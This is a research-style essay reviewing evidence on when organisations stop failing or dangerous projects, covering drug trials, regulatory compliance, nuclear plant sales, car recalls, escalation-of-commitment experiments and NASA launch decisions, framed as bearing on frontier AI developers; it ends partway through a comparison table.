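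One study compared drugs that companies had developed themselves with drugs that the same companies had licensed from others. In Phase II, bonus schemes were associated with a lower success rate for in-house drugs relative to licensed ones. In Phases I and III, they were associated with no difference or a higher relative success rate. The study's proposed explanation is that before Phase II a research team knows more than its superiors about how weak a drug is, so it can push the drug forward with little risk of blame. When such a drug finally fails, "team members may be praised for their perseverance", according to an industry analysis quoted in the study. Companies choose their own pay schemes, so a company that was short of good drugs might have both introduced bonuses and pushed weak projects for that reason. The comparison with licensed drugs reduces this problem but probably doesn't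 remove it.

Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied escalation of commitment in a much larger sample of 11,228 drug projects that US companies began between 1985 and 2019. The average company had 136 projects under development. They compared each trial's announced completion date with the actual date, then checked whether the company continued to the next phase. The average delay was nearly a year. The money a delay costs has already been spent by the time the trial ends, so a delay should not make a company more willing to continue.

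Companies were less likely to drop delayed drugs. A delay one standard deviation longer lowered the chance of stopping by about 4.4 percentage points, from an average of 31%. A company might have learned something encouraging during the extra time, so Guenzel and Liu isolated the delays that arose because hospitals and clinics near the trial were crowded with other trials, which should be unrelated to the drug's merits. Those delays had an effect of about the same size. Delay was also unrelated to independent estimates of a drug's chance of approval.

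The effect was nearly the same in companies with more than ten drugs under development, so having alternatives did little to reduce it. It was about twice as large when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). It was also stronger where the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price. If these results are right, changing the person who decides may do more to make stopping possible than adding other products.

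In Guenzel and Liu's data, companies with more projects stopped them slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against Guedj and Scharfstein than it looks, because the analysis compares each company with itself at different times and so leaves out most of the difference between small and large companies. Guenzel and Liu also excluded trials that had missed their goals, so most halts in their sample were decisions to drop drugs that had done reasonably well so far. These resemble safety halts even less than the halts in the cancer study do.

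### Reactions to a rival's failure

When a rival abandons a similar drug, a company has one fewer competitor but also learns that their shared approach may not work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug has a 30% chance of success, would earn 100 if it succeeded and costs another 25 to finish. Continuing is worth 30 − 25 = 5, so the company continues. If the rival's failure cuts the chance of success to 15% and raises the earnings from success to 150, expected earnings fall to 22.5, which is less than the remaining cost, and the company should stop.

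*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) compares the rates at which companies dropped drug projects in Phase II trials before and after a competitor's project failed, using data from 1997 to 2014. Companies dropped their own projects at a 23% higher rate after a rival project using the same technology failed. The rate more than doubled if the rival project also targeted the same disease, and rose 18% if it targeted a different one. A failure in the same disease with a different technology made no difference on average. The main weakness is that two similar drugs may fail independently at about the same time for the same reason, which would look like one company reacting to the other. Krieger ran several checks for this and concluded that it did not explain the results.

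The study bears on the prediction that competition makes builders unwilling to stop, though it doesn't sort companies by type. Companies in a race often stopped when a rival dropped out, even though staying in would have left them a larger share of the market. They stopped because the news lowered their own expected profit. Competitors will probably take a warning less seriously if it concerns harm to other people. Companies also responded less to every kind of news when their projects were in the final stage of trials, so a warning that arrives late in a project may have less effect even when it is relevant.

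### Public and private owners under the same rules

Public agencies rarely develop medicines themselves, so a comparison with governments has to come from another field. Konisky and Teodoro used two US environmental laws to test their argument that governments regulate themselves badly. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants, about 11% of them publicly owned, and 1,009 hospitals, about 18% of them publicly owned. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. Public bodies owned 89% of these utilities.

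In a given year, just over 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke an air-pollution rule, and just over 5% were "high-priority violators", which usually means they had failed to meet an actual pollution standard. After adjusting for size, past violations, inspections, local incomes and other factors, the researchers estimated that public ownership raised each probability by about one percentage point, a relative increase of about 9% for all violations and 20% for high-priority ones. Public water utilities had about 14% more health violations than similar private ones and 29% more monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples often enough.

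Regulators also seemed to treat public violators more leniently, but the evidence for this is weaker. Public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules were about 20% less likely than private ones to receive a financial penalty, but only about 1% less likely to receive any sanction. Public water utilities were about 3% less likely to face formal action. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that significance matters less here because their data cover nearly every regulated plant. This is only partly convincing, since their theory is about agencies in general, and chance still affects which plants break a rule in a given year.

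The difference in violations between public and private owners was no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, possibly because the facilities were so varied. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read its figures as broadly consistent with their own. Public bodies may also have harder jobs, because a city often has to run the hospital or waterworks that no company wants. Adjusting for local poverty can only partly correct for that.

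Nearly nine in ten of the public power plants belonged to local authorities, as did about 95% of the public water utilities. A town that cannot raise its water charges is a poor model for a national agency with a large budget and the president's attention. The study is evidence against the idea that public owners are naturally more careful, but it does not show whether they would stop a dangerous project. Breaking a rule about water samples is very different from refusing to shut down a plant, and the penalty data cover fines and formal orders in general, without counting closures separately.

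In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned that privatisation could bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability, and suggested stronger incentives and more help for public agencies instead.

### Nuclear plants after a sale

Beginning in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the commercial nuclear reactors in the United States to independent companies that had to sell their electricity at market prices. Some officials feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same period at reactors that stayed with their old owners. This design controls for fixed differences between the two groups and for trends that affected the whole industry.

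Safety at the reactors did not get worse after they were sold and may have improved. Hausman reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less exposure of workers to radiation, and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Output also rose by about 10 percentage points, which might have been expected to cause more accidents. The proposed explanation is that a reactor is very cheap to run once built, so each day of lost production is expensive for a company selling at market prices. That gives the company more reason to spend money on maintenance than a utility had when its regulator let it recover its costs.

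Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and it was not significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). The dispute is over whether the sales improved safety, so the more cautious conclusion that they did no measurable harm seems fairly secure.

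These sales mainly moved reactors from one sort of private owner to another, because most of the utilities that sold them were investor-owned companies with regulated prices. The sales are therefore a weak test of public against private ownership, though they are often treated as one. Ownership also became more concentrated. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that most nuclear companies had owned only one or two reactors before the sales, whereas three companies later controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity. Any improvement might have come from market prices, new managers or the experience of running a whole fleet.

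A fall in emergency shutdowns is also hard to interpret as evidence about willingness to stop, because it could mean that less was going wrong or that operators had become slower to shut a reactor down. Fires and radiation exposure fell at the same time, which makes the first explanation more likely. But the incentive Hausman describes could produce both effects. An owner who loses a lot of money every day a reactor is idle has reason to prevent faults, but also to keep running when it is unclear whether there is a fault.

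Hausman accepts that the argument depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Limited liability means the owner would not pay the full cost of a disaster, and nobody can measure the risk of a disaster directly from small incidents. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may also skip repairs, because the plant has few future profits left to protect. Something similar could happen at any company that thinks it is about to fail.

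### Car recalls

A recall is closer to a safety halt than anything in the drug studies, because a carmaker that has found a defect must decide whether to act on it. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) assembled data on 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers in the United States between 2009 and 2018. Carmakers must give the government a chronology of each recall, which the researchers used to find when the company first learned of the defect. The time from then to the recall is a direct measure of hesitation, which Eilert and colleagues (2017) also used. Researchers can compare it between companies with narrow and wide ranges of cars.

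The measure would make careless companies look better than they are. The carmaker itself supplies the chronology, so a company that is slow to investigate complaints will report becoming aware of a defect late and then appear to act promptly. The data also exclude defects that a company never recalls.

*Before It's Too Late* combines a mathematical model with data from the car industry to study investigation and timing together. It predicts that a profit-maximising company will consider delaying a recall if it notices the defect early or if media coverage would do more damage to sales, and the industry data support its predictions. The first condition is worrying because a company that notices a defect early could fix it before many people had bought the car. But a recall at that stage presumably also puts most of the model's future sales at risk. If the same reasoning holds elsewhere, a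 company will be most tempted to wait when its main product is new and selling well, and a company with only one product has no other income in the meantime.

### Which parts of the claim have statistical support

The first part of the claim, about single-purpose companies, has moderate support from one industry. One-product drug companies with plenty of cash continued developing weak drugs more often than large companies did, but those short of cash hardly differed from large companies. The second part, about multi-product parents, rests mostly on the same comparison. The later studies show that large companies can be just as reluctant to stop a project when bonuses or a long-serving chief executive give someone a reason to continue.

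There is no comparable evidence for the third part. Statistics on public owners measure compliance with rules, and they are slight evidence against the idea that governments are more careful. None of these studies includes a consortium, and there may be too few large international projects for statistics to be very useful.

Nobody seems to have measured how often different kinds of builder stop projects that are both profitable and dangerous, which is what matters most for frontier AI. A researcher could adapt Krieger's method by finding a safety warning about a technology that start-ups, large firms and public agencies were all using, and recording which of them halted their work and how soon. Because they would all have received the same warning at the same time, this would remove much of the doubt about whether some builders simply had safer projects. Civil aviation and nuclear power might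 supply enough such warnings, since public and private operators in both fields have used the same equipment.

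## Experiments on the decision to continue or stop

A case history shows what one organisation did once, with particular people and rules. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same failing project and vary one thing, such as whether the person deciding also made the original choice. They have done this since the 1970s, mostly with invented companies. The results bear on escalation of commitment and on the idea that someone outside a project should decide whether it continues.

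### Responsibility for the first choice

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw ran the founding experiment in 1976 with business students. They read about a struggling company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Some students chose which division would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. Five years later in the story, the chosen division had either recovered or was losing even more money, and every student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

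The students who had made the first choice gave their division more money after bad results (64.8% on average, or about $13 million) than after good ones (46.0%, or about $9 million), according to Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*. The tendency was weaker among students who had not made that choice. *Vicarious Entrapment* gives the usual explanation that people want to think well of themselves, so after a failure they invest more in the hope of proving they were right.

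Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's original materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. They made seven comparisons with 365 people, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. In five of the seven, people reinvested less after bad results than after good ones, and the overall averages were almost equal (54.1% and 55.2%). People may think about advertising differently from research, but Singer and Singer had already repeated part of the research version with 96 people, who reinvested only 46% after bad results.

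Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 Polish speakers. Participants put more money into whichever division had done better, and having made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. The researchers left out a step in which the students who made the first choice in Staw's study explained it in writing. This could have weakened the effect if explaining a choice helps commit people to it. FORRT's public register of replications lists one other attempt at Staw's study, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, with mixed results. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

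In 2012, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation. Pooling many studies gives a more precise average, but it cannot fully correct for unpublished null results. Large new replications are therefore a better guide to whether responsibility matters, and so far they suggest that its effect is small or depends on details of the set-up.

Staw's design also has a flaw that more participants would not fix. The students did not know what either division would earn from new money, so they could not work out the best way to split it, and giving more to the weaker division might have been sensible. Even a reliable effect would therefore not show that people decide badly when they are responsible for the earlier choice, only that they decide differently.

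### A product that ought to be dropped

William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin gave senior managers a new product that was clearly failing. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of the managers kept it, depending on the condition. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information dropped it.

*Stuck in the Past* used a similar case to find out why people carry on. In it, 142 business students and middle managers considered whether a company should spend $2.5 million to launch an improved valve for lorries. Two years after the launch, the valve had a disappointing market share because of a production fault that nobody could correct. The company could expect to earn less by continuing than by selling the equipment immediately. After the researchers excluded 12 people who had opposed the launch or seemed likely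 to, 68 of the remaining 130 (52%) kept the valve.

Some participants had made the launch decision themselves, knowing success would probably put them on a fast track to senior management. The rest had only given anonymous estimates to a boss, who made the decision. They then worked on something else until the company called them back two years later. Comparing the two groups separates two possible causes of escalation, having made the decision and having believed in the product.

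Belief in the project seemed to matter more than responsibility for it. People who had started with high hopes interpreted the bad news too optimistically, whether or not they had made the launch decision, and so overestimated p, the chance of success in the continuation inequality. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey make a related argument about experiments like Staw's in *Preference-based escalation*. People who choose a project usually like it, whereas a group that has a project assigned to it includes some who would have chosen the other one. A difference between the groups may therefore come from liking the project rather than from being responsible for it.

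Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that responsibility for the first decision is not the main cause of escalation. That conclusion is probably too strong. When they adjusted for beliefs, their estimate of responsibility's effect hardly changed (from 0.85 to 0.80 on their scale). It stopped being statistically significant mainly because it became less precise. Their data are compatible with responsibility having a real effect in addition to the effect of belief.

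### Advance rules and new decision-makers

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, also tested five ways of helping managers to stop. Better information made little difference. Asking managers to set their own stopping rule at launch did not help much either, and some later ignored it. The most effective remedies were having managers accept a stopping rule written by someone else before launch and having a new person make the second decision.

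If this holds outside the laboratory, it matters a lot who writes a stopping rule. A hold point that needs another body's approval resembles the rule that worked, while a safety threshold that a company sets for itself, and can revise when it gets close, resembles the one that managers ignored. But a rule about market share is easy to write because everyone knows how to measure it. It is much harder to specify in advance which test result should stop work on a technology whose dangers nobody has seen yet.

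A new decision-maker may help because that person never had high hopes for the project, so Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend someone "with no prior beliefs about the project". In their experiment, people who had liked the valve at the start tended to keep it even if they had not launched it and had spent two years elsewhere. A successor who rose through the project, or was chosen for their enthusiasm about it, might be no improvement. Biyalogorsky and colleagues also cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

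Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, found even less benefit from a change. They gave 123 employees of an international engineering firm a scenario written with the firm's management. In it, the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a customer and spent $60,000, but the sale now seemed likely to go to a competitor. Participants could accept the $60,000 loss or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Continuing meant an expected loss of $80,000 (0.8 × $100,000), so stopping was better on average.

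Half the participants read that they had authorised the spending, and the other half read that a predecessor had. The researchers also varied whether the bad news came with praise for good judgement or blame for poor judgement. The table shows the share who continued.

| Who authorised the spending | Praise | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

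Across both columns, 50% of the responsible participants continued, compared with 45% of the others. Replacing the decision-maker seemed to help after praise but not after blame. Barton and colleagues suggest that a firm might do better to keep the original manager and present disappointing results harshly.

The evidence for that advice is weak. The praise and blame conditions also described the choice differently, one as money saved or earned back and the other as money lost, so the wording could have caused some of the difference. Harsh treatment might also lead managers to hide bad results, which the experiment could not detect because it gave everyone accurate information. For safety, hidden warnings would probably do more harm than a few managers being slow to stop.

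A new manager may also worry about appearing weak. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found that people place more trust in decision-makers who escalate their commitment. If employees and investors react the same way, a leader who stops a project may lose some of their trust even if stopping was right.

### Near misses

A project can also seem safer than it is because it has been lucky. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. NASA had such warnings before it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

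Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked people to rate a project manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Students rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and differently from the one whose mission failed. NASA employees and contractors did the same, so familiarity with space missions evidently did not stop them from crediting the manager for good luck.

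In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on the chance of failure, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that near misses lower the felt risk.

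A run of safe flights can reasonably increase confidence, but it is usually weak evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers think a spacecraft is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of being lost on each flight. Their overall estimate of the risk is 5.5%, and three flights without trouble should lower it only to about 4.9%.

A near miss should often raise the estimated risk. Suppose the safer design would return damaged from 5% of its flights and the more dangerous one from 30%. If the first flight returns damaged, the probability that the design is the more dangerous one rises from 50% to 30/(30 + 5), or about 86%, and the estimated risk of losing the next flight rises to about 8.7%. Someone who records the flight only as a success will miss this increase.

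How people interpret a near miss seems to affect the risks they take afterwards. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) describes later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. They found that people who think of near misses as "disasters that did not occur" underestimate the danger and take more risks afterwards, while people who think of them as disasters that almost happened are more likely to take precautions. An organisation might therefore make stopping easier by requiring every near-miss report to state how close the event came to disaster and what prevented it.

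There is some evidence that whole organisations make the same mistake. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learn from close calls but may also take an averted collision as proof that their safety systems work. Airlines have unusually many flights to learn from, while a builder of a new technology has far fewer events to compare, and its only evidence may be its own lucky outcomes.

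### Applying the experiments to large organisations

None of these experiments assigned people to a start-up, a large firm, a ministry or a consortium, so they cannot show directly which kind of builder stops most readily. They also tested individuals, whereas a board or committee usually decides whether a large project continues. A group might include someone who never believed in the project, but it might also silence that person.

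Participants had little at stake. Armstrong and colleagues recruited some of theirs with free doughnuts and a chance to win $50. A manager whose career is at risk might think harder about the evidence, or might have a stronger reason to ignore it. The experiments also had no equivalent of the contractors, lenders and local politicians who had an interest in projects such as the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York.

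Using students is probably a smaller problem. Biyalogorsky and colleagues repeated the control condition of the 1997 study with 20 of their own participants, and 12 (60%) dropped the product, compared with 27 of 41 senior managers (66%). The other 34% of managers kept the product, which is below the range of 45% to 100% given for keeping it, so that range presumably leaves out the control condition.

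A more serious difference is that the company stood to gain more by selling the equipment than by keeping the valve, so a careful look at the forecasts would have been enough to justify dropping the valve. Like the cancer-drug trials, the experiment does not show what managers would do about a product that is profitable but dangerous. Correcting over-optimism about profits would not be enough to stop such a product.

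The experiments suggest that an organisation's form could matter indirectly, because some organisations can more easily find a decision-maker who had no earlier hopes for the project. A large firm can give the decision to an executive who has spent years on different products, while most people at a single-product company probably joined because they believed in that product. A ministry that has promoted a project for a decade may find it just as hard. Either the ministry or the single-product company could hand the decision to outsiders, but some managers ignored their own stopping rules, which suggests that this will help only if the organisation cannot easily take the decision back.

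## NASA: groundings, cancellations and launches that went ahead

NASA has stopped flying after accidents, cancelled work before it hurt anyone, and launched crews despite engineers' objections. It is a US government agency that directs its own projects but buys most of its hardware from large companies, so these cases are relevant to both government builders and parent companies with many products.

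### Groundings after fatal accidents

A fire during a launch-pad test killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts on 27 January 1967. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003. All seven crew members died in each shuttle accident. NASA flew no crews for more than eighteen months after the Apollo fire, and for more than two years after each shuttle loss.

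The groundings followed deaths, so they are weak evidence of NASA's willingness to stop. How they ended is more informative, because outsiders gained more say over the conditions for flying again. On the evening of the Apollo fire, NASA's head, James Webb, told President Johnson that NASA was best qualified to investigate, according to NASA's history of the later return to flight. NASA then rebuilt the cabin with a faster hatch and less flammable material. After Challenger, the White House appointed an outside commission, and NASA had to redesign the joint that had failed.

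The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and required NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The recommendations went beyond repairs. *CAIB recommendations* (2003) required managers to train for emergencies in which they might lose a shuttle or its crew. The board also wanted an independent engineering authority to verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and to oversee requests to waive safety rules. It required that this authority have no responsibility for "schedule and program cost", as quoted by Spaceflight Now. The board did not trust the extra care that follows an accident to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

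### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger's booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between them. Since December 1982, NASA had classed these seals as parts that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed. After finding a damaged seal in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, put a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials in charge of the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

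Morton Thiokol, a large firm with other businesses, made the boosters at its Wasatch division in Utah. On the afternoon of 27 January, the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would fall well below freezing overnight. On the coldest earlier launch, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past them than on any other flight.

At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol told Marshall that NASA should wait until midday or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood this as advice to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell the manager of the whole shuttle programme.

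A second call began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, explained that cold would harden the rubber seals, so they would close the gap more slowly. He had no figures for the danger, and somebody pointed out that gas had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F. Robert Lund, the division's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported Lund.

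Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the call, and the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch.

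Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line had further comments, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay, but the Marshall managers there did not pass the dispute on. The launch director, Gene Thomas, and three other senior officials later testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about them.

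The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference. Lund said that Thiokol was used to proving that its rocket was ready, but had found itself that evening trying to prove that it would fail. The engineers could hardly have proved that. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, observed that five of the seals did not fail even on the fatal flight.

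The case counts against the idea that a firm with other products can easily afford to say no. Those products are little help if the managers making the decision run a division that depends on one customer. Thiokol effectively had a veto, since Hardy had promised not to overrule the company, but a veto is useful only if the person holding it judges independently.

Postponing the launch for a day would have done little harm, but admitting that cold joints were the reason might have grounded the shuttle for months. NASA had already postponed the launch once that day because of crosswinds, presumably without much argument because a wind limit already existed. There was no limit for joint temperature, and Mulloy objected to creating one on the eve of a launch. He pointed out that a limit of 53°F might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

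### The Shuttle-Centaur

NASA had planned to launch two probes in May 1986, one to Jupiter and one to study the Sun, using a rocket stage called Centaur that would ride into orbit in the shuttle's cargo bay. The Los Angeles Times' *Launch of Deep-Space Payloads in Limbo* reports that the crew would have had to dump 17,500 gallons of fuel before an emergency landing, and that officials and astronauts at the Johnson Space Center were unhappy about the plan's safety. In NASASpaceflight's *Flights of the ‘Death Star’* (2005), the astronaut Rick Hauck recalls that Centaur had not been designed for crewed flights.

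These worries did not stop the Centaur project before Challenger. NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, cancelled it on 19 June 1986, less than five months after the accident. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Cancels Jupiter, Sun Rocket* reported Fletcher's statement that Centaur did not meet the safety criteria NASA was applying to other shuttle cargo. The project had cost about $1 billion, and the cancellation delayed the two missions by years.

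This is one of the clearest cases of a state agency cancelling its own work on safety grounds before that work had caused harm, but the decision was not wholly voluntary. Stars and Stripes (1987) reports that earlier that month congressional leaders had pressed NASA to stop, after staff of a House subcommittee investigated. It also describes earlier concern inside the programme about inadequate ground tests and the many waivers NASA had approved. Cancelling was easier because the shuttle was grounded and could not have launched the probes in May anyway. If Challenger had flown safely, NASA would probably have launched with Centaur a few months later.

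### Discovery in 2006 and the Hubble repair mission

NASA lost Columbia because insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the orbiter's heat protection. Foam had come off on earlier flights that landed safely, and NASA had kept flying. The near-miss experiments suggest why those safe landings could have made the danger seem smaller.

In June 2006 NASA considered whether to launch the shuttle Discovery while parts of its tank, called ice-frost ramps, could still shed foam. Bryan O'Connor, the agency's safety chief, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, refused to endorse the launch. According to Spaceflight Now, no shuttle had ever flown with a system that NASA formally classed as an "unacceptable risk". The administrator, Michael Griffin, approved the launch, and Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

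Unlike the Thiokol engineers' warnings, these objections reached NASA's top officials. O'Connor and Scolese (2006), in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, said that they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before flying but did not believe the crew was in danger. They reasoned, as *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts* explains, that the astronauts could take refuge on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Griffin also had a deadline, because the Bush administration wanted the station complete and the shuttle retired by 2010. Spaceflight Now quotes him saying that NASA would have to accept "some programmatic risks" to meet it.

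Griffin's decision may have been reasonable, since delaying this flight could have made later ones more rushed. The safe landing is weak evidence either way. The case shows that an agency can hear expert objections without being bound by them. O'Connor and Scolese could record their dissent when they signed the flight readiness certificate, but Griffin could launch without their agreement.

A safe fallback for the crew can make it easier both to stop and to continue. After the Columbia accident, NASA cancelled a shuttle mission to repair the Hubble Space Telescope under Griffin's predecessor. A crew at Hubble could not have reached the space station if their shuttle was damaged. Griffin later reinstated the mission, and it flew with a second shuttle ready to rescue the crew. In practice, the cancellation became a pause, which ended partly because NASA had found a way to make the remaining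 danger more acceptable.

### Starliner

Boeing designed and built Starliner, a capsule for taking astronauts to the space station, but NASA paid for it under contract and decided whether to fly astronauts in it. In 2024 NASA launched a crew in a Starliner with known faults, then decided three months later not to bring them home in it.

The capsule already had a poor record. On its first uncrewed test flight, in 2019, a clock error led to excessive thruster firings, and ten thrusters shut down. Three failed on another uncrewed flight in 2022. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter to staff, NASA's present administrator says that investigators often fixed the immediate problem or accepted it as unexplained without finding the root cause.

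NASA launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams in the Starliner capsule on 5 June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed, and they could no longer fully control the capsule. They docked only after four thrusters had recovered. NASA then spent much of the summer testing thrusters on the ground, and in September it brought Starliner back without a crew. Wilmore and Williams came home in March 2025 in a SpaceX Crew Dragon.

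NASA seems to have been right to return the capsule empty. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes a separate thruster failure during the descent that left only one working thruster to control the capsule in one direction. The capsule landed safely, so Wilmore and Williams would probably have survived the journey, but they would have died if that last thruster had also failed.

NASA released a 312-page investigation report on the flight in February 2026. It draws on 66 interviews and criticizes NASA as much as Boeing. NASA's "hands-off approach" to the contract had left it knowing too little about the spacecraft, and Boeing's design let the thrusters run outside the conditions they had been qualified for. NASA now accepts that its desire to keep two companies able to carry astronauts influenced technical decisions.

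The programme was also under constant pressure to launch. Isaacman counts more than thirty scheduled launch attempts. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, a planned launch date was no more than six months away. A deadline that is always close may do more harm than a tight but realistic one, because there is never a good time to begin a long investigation.

Arguments about Starliner's return resembled the Challenger teleconference. Some participants felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One interviewee compared presenting an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill". In 2024, The Space Review reported that NASA officials called the decision to return the capsule empty unanimous, and Steve Stich, who managed the programme, denied that the debate had been heated. People interviewed later remembered yelling, which suggests that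 an agency's public account of a safety decision can leave out a good deal.

NASA did not classify the flight as a serious mishap until 2026, although its cost was a hundred times the threshold, and it first let the programme investigate itself. Isaacman said that concern for the programme's reputation contributed to the delay. He took over after these events, so he had less reason than the people involved to defend what happened, but the investigation's detailed interviews support much of the criticism.

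Before flying another crew on Starliner, NASA must understand and correct the technical causes, fully qualify the propulsion system and carry out the appropriate recommendations. In November 2025, it planned to launch the capsule with cargo as early as April 2026. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives January 2027 as the new date. Wall (2026) reports in *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028* that NASA is unsure when it will certify the capsule for crews.

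So far, NASA has let the date depend on the work. It has not given up on the project, and NASA (2026) announced plans to add crewed missions and certify another rocket for Starliner. Isaacman still defends having two suppliers, an aim that helped push the agency into launching too early.

### The Artemis II heat shield

When the Orion capsule returned to Earth from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon, its heat shield lost charred material in more than 100 places where engineers had expected it to wear away evenly. Artemis II was due to carry four astronauts in a capsule with a heat shield of the same design. In May 2024 NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, listed the problem among several that posed "significant risks to the safety of the crew", but also credited the agency with working on them (NASA OIG, 2024).

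NASA spent much of 2024 investigating why Orion's heat shield had cracked. The spacecraft had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then made its final descent. Between the two dips, gas built up inside the shield and could not escape, so the outer layer cracked. Earlier ground tests had missed this because they used much more intense heating. Engineers reproduced the cracking in the laboratory. They also found that parts of the shield that let gas through had not cracked. NASA reports 121 tests and says an independent review team agreed about the cause.

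NASA decided to keep the shield it had already built and change the re-entry path. It planned to use a more permeable material on later missions. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, objected that NASA had not first tried the new path without a crew, as Scientific American reported. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, had served on the independent review team and supported the flight. But he told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that this was "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts.

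Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and brought its crew home safely. NASA (2026) announced in October that further analysis had confirmed the heat shield performed as expected. It lost char in nine places, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026).

This result is better evidence for the engineers' judgement than Discovery's safe landing in 2006. They had predicted that a different re-entry would reduce the damage, and the damage fell by about 90%. NASA's first inspection also found that the shield had behaved much as it did in ground tests. But one successful flight can't show that the risk was low. It also doesn't settle Camarda's objection, because an uncrewed test could have produced the same evidence without risking four lives.

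### What separated the halts from the failures to halt

The table compares six decisions for which the evidence is fairly detailed.

| Decision | Result | Years since NASA last lost a spacecraft crew | Main alternative | Schedule pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger launch, 1986 | Went ahead | 19 | Wait for warmer weather | Strong |
| Shuttle-Centaur, 1986 | Cancelled | Less than 1 | Launch the probes years later | Weak, since the shuttle was grounded |
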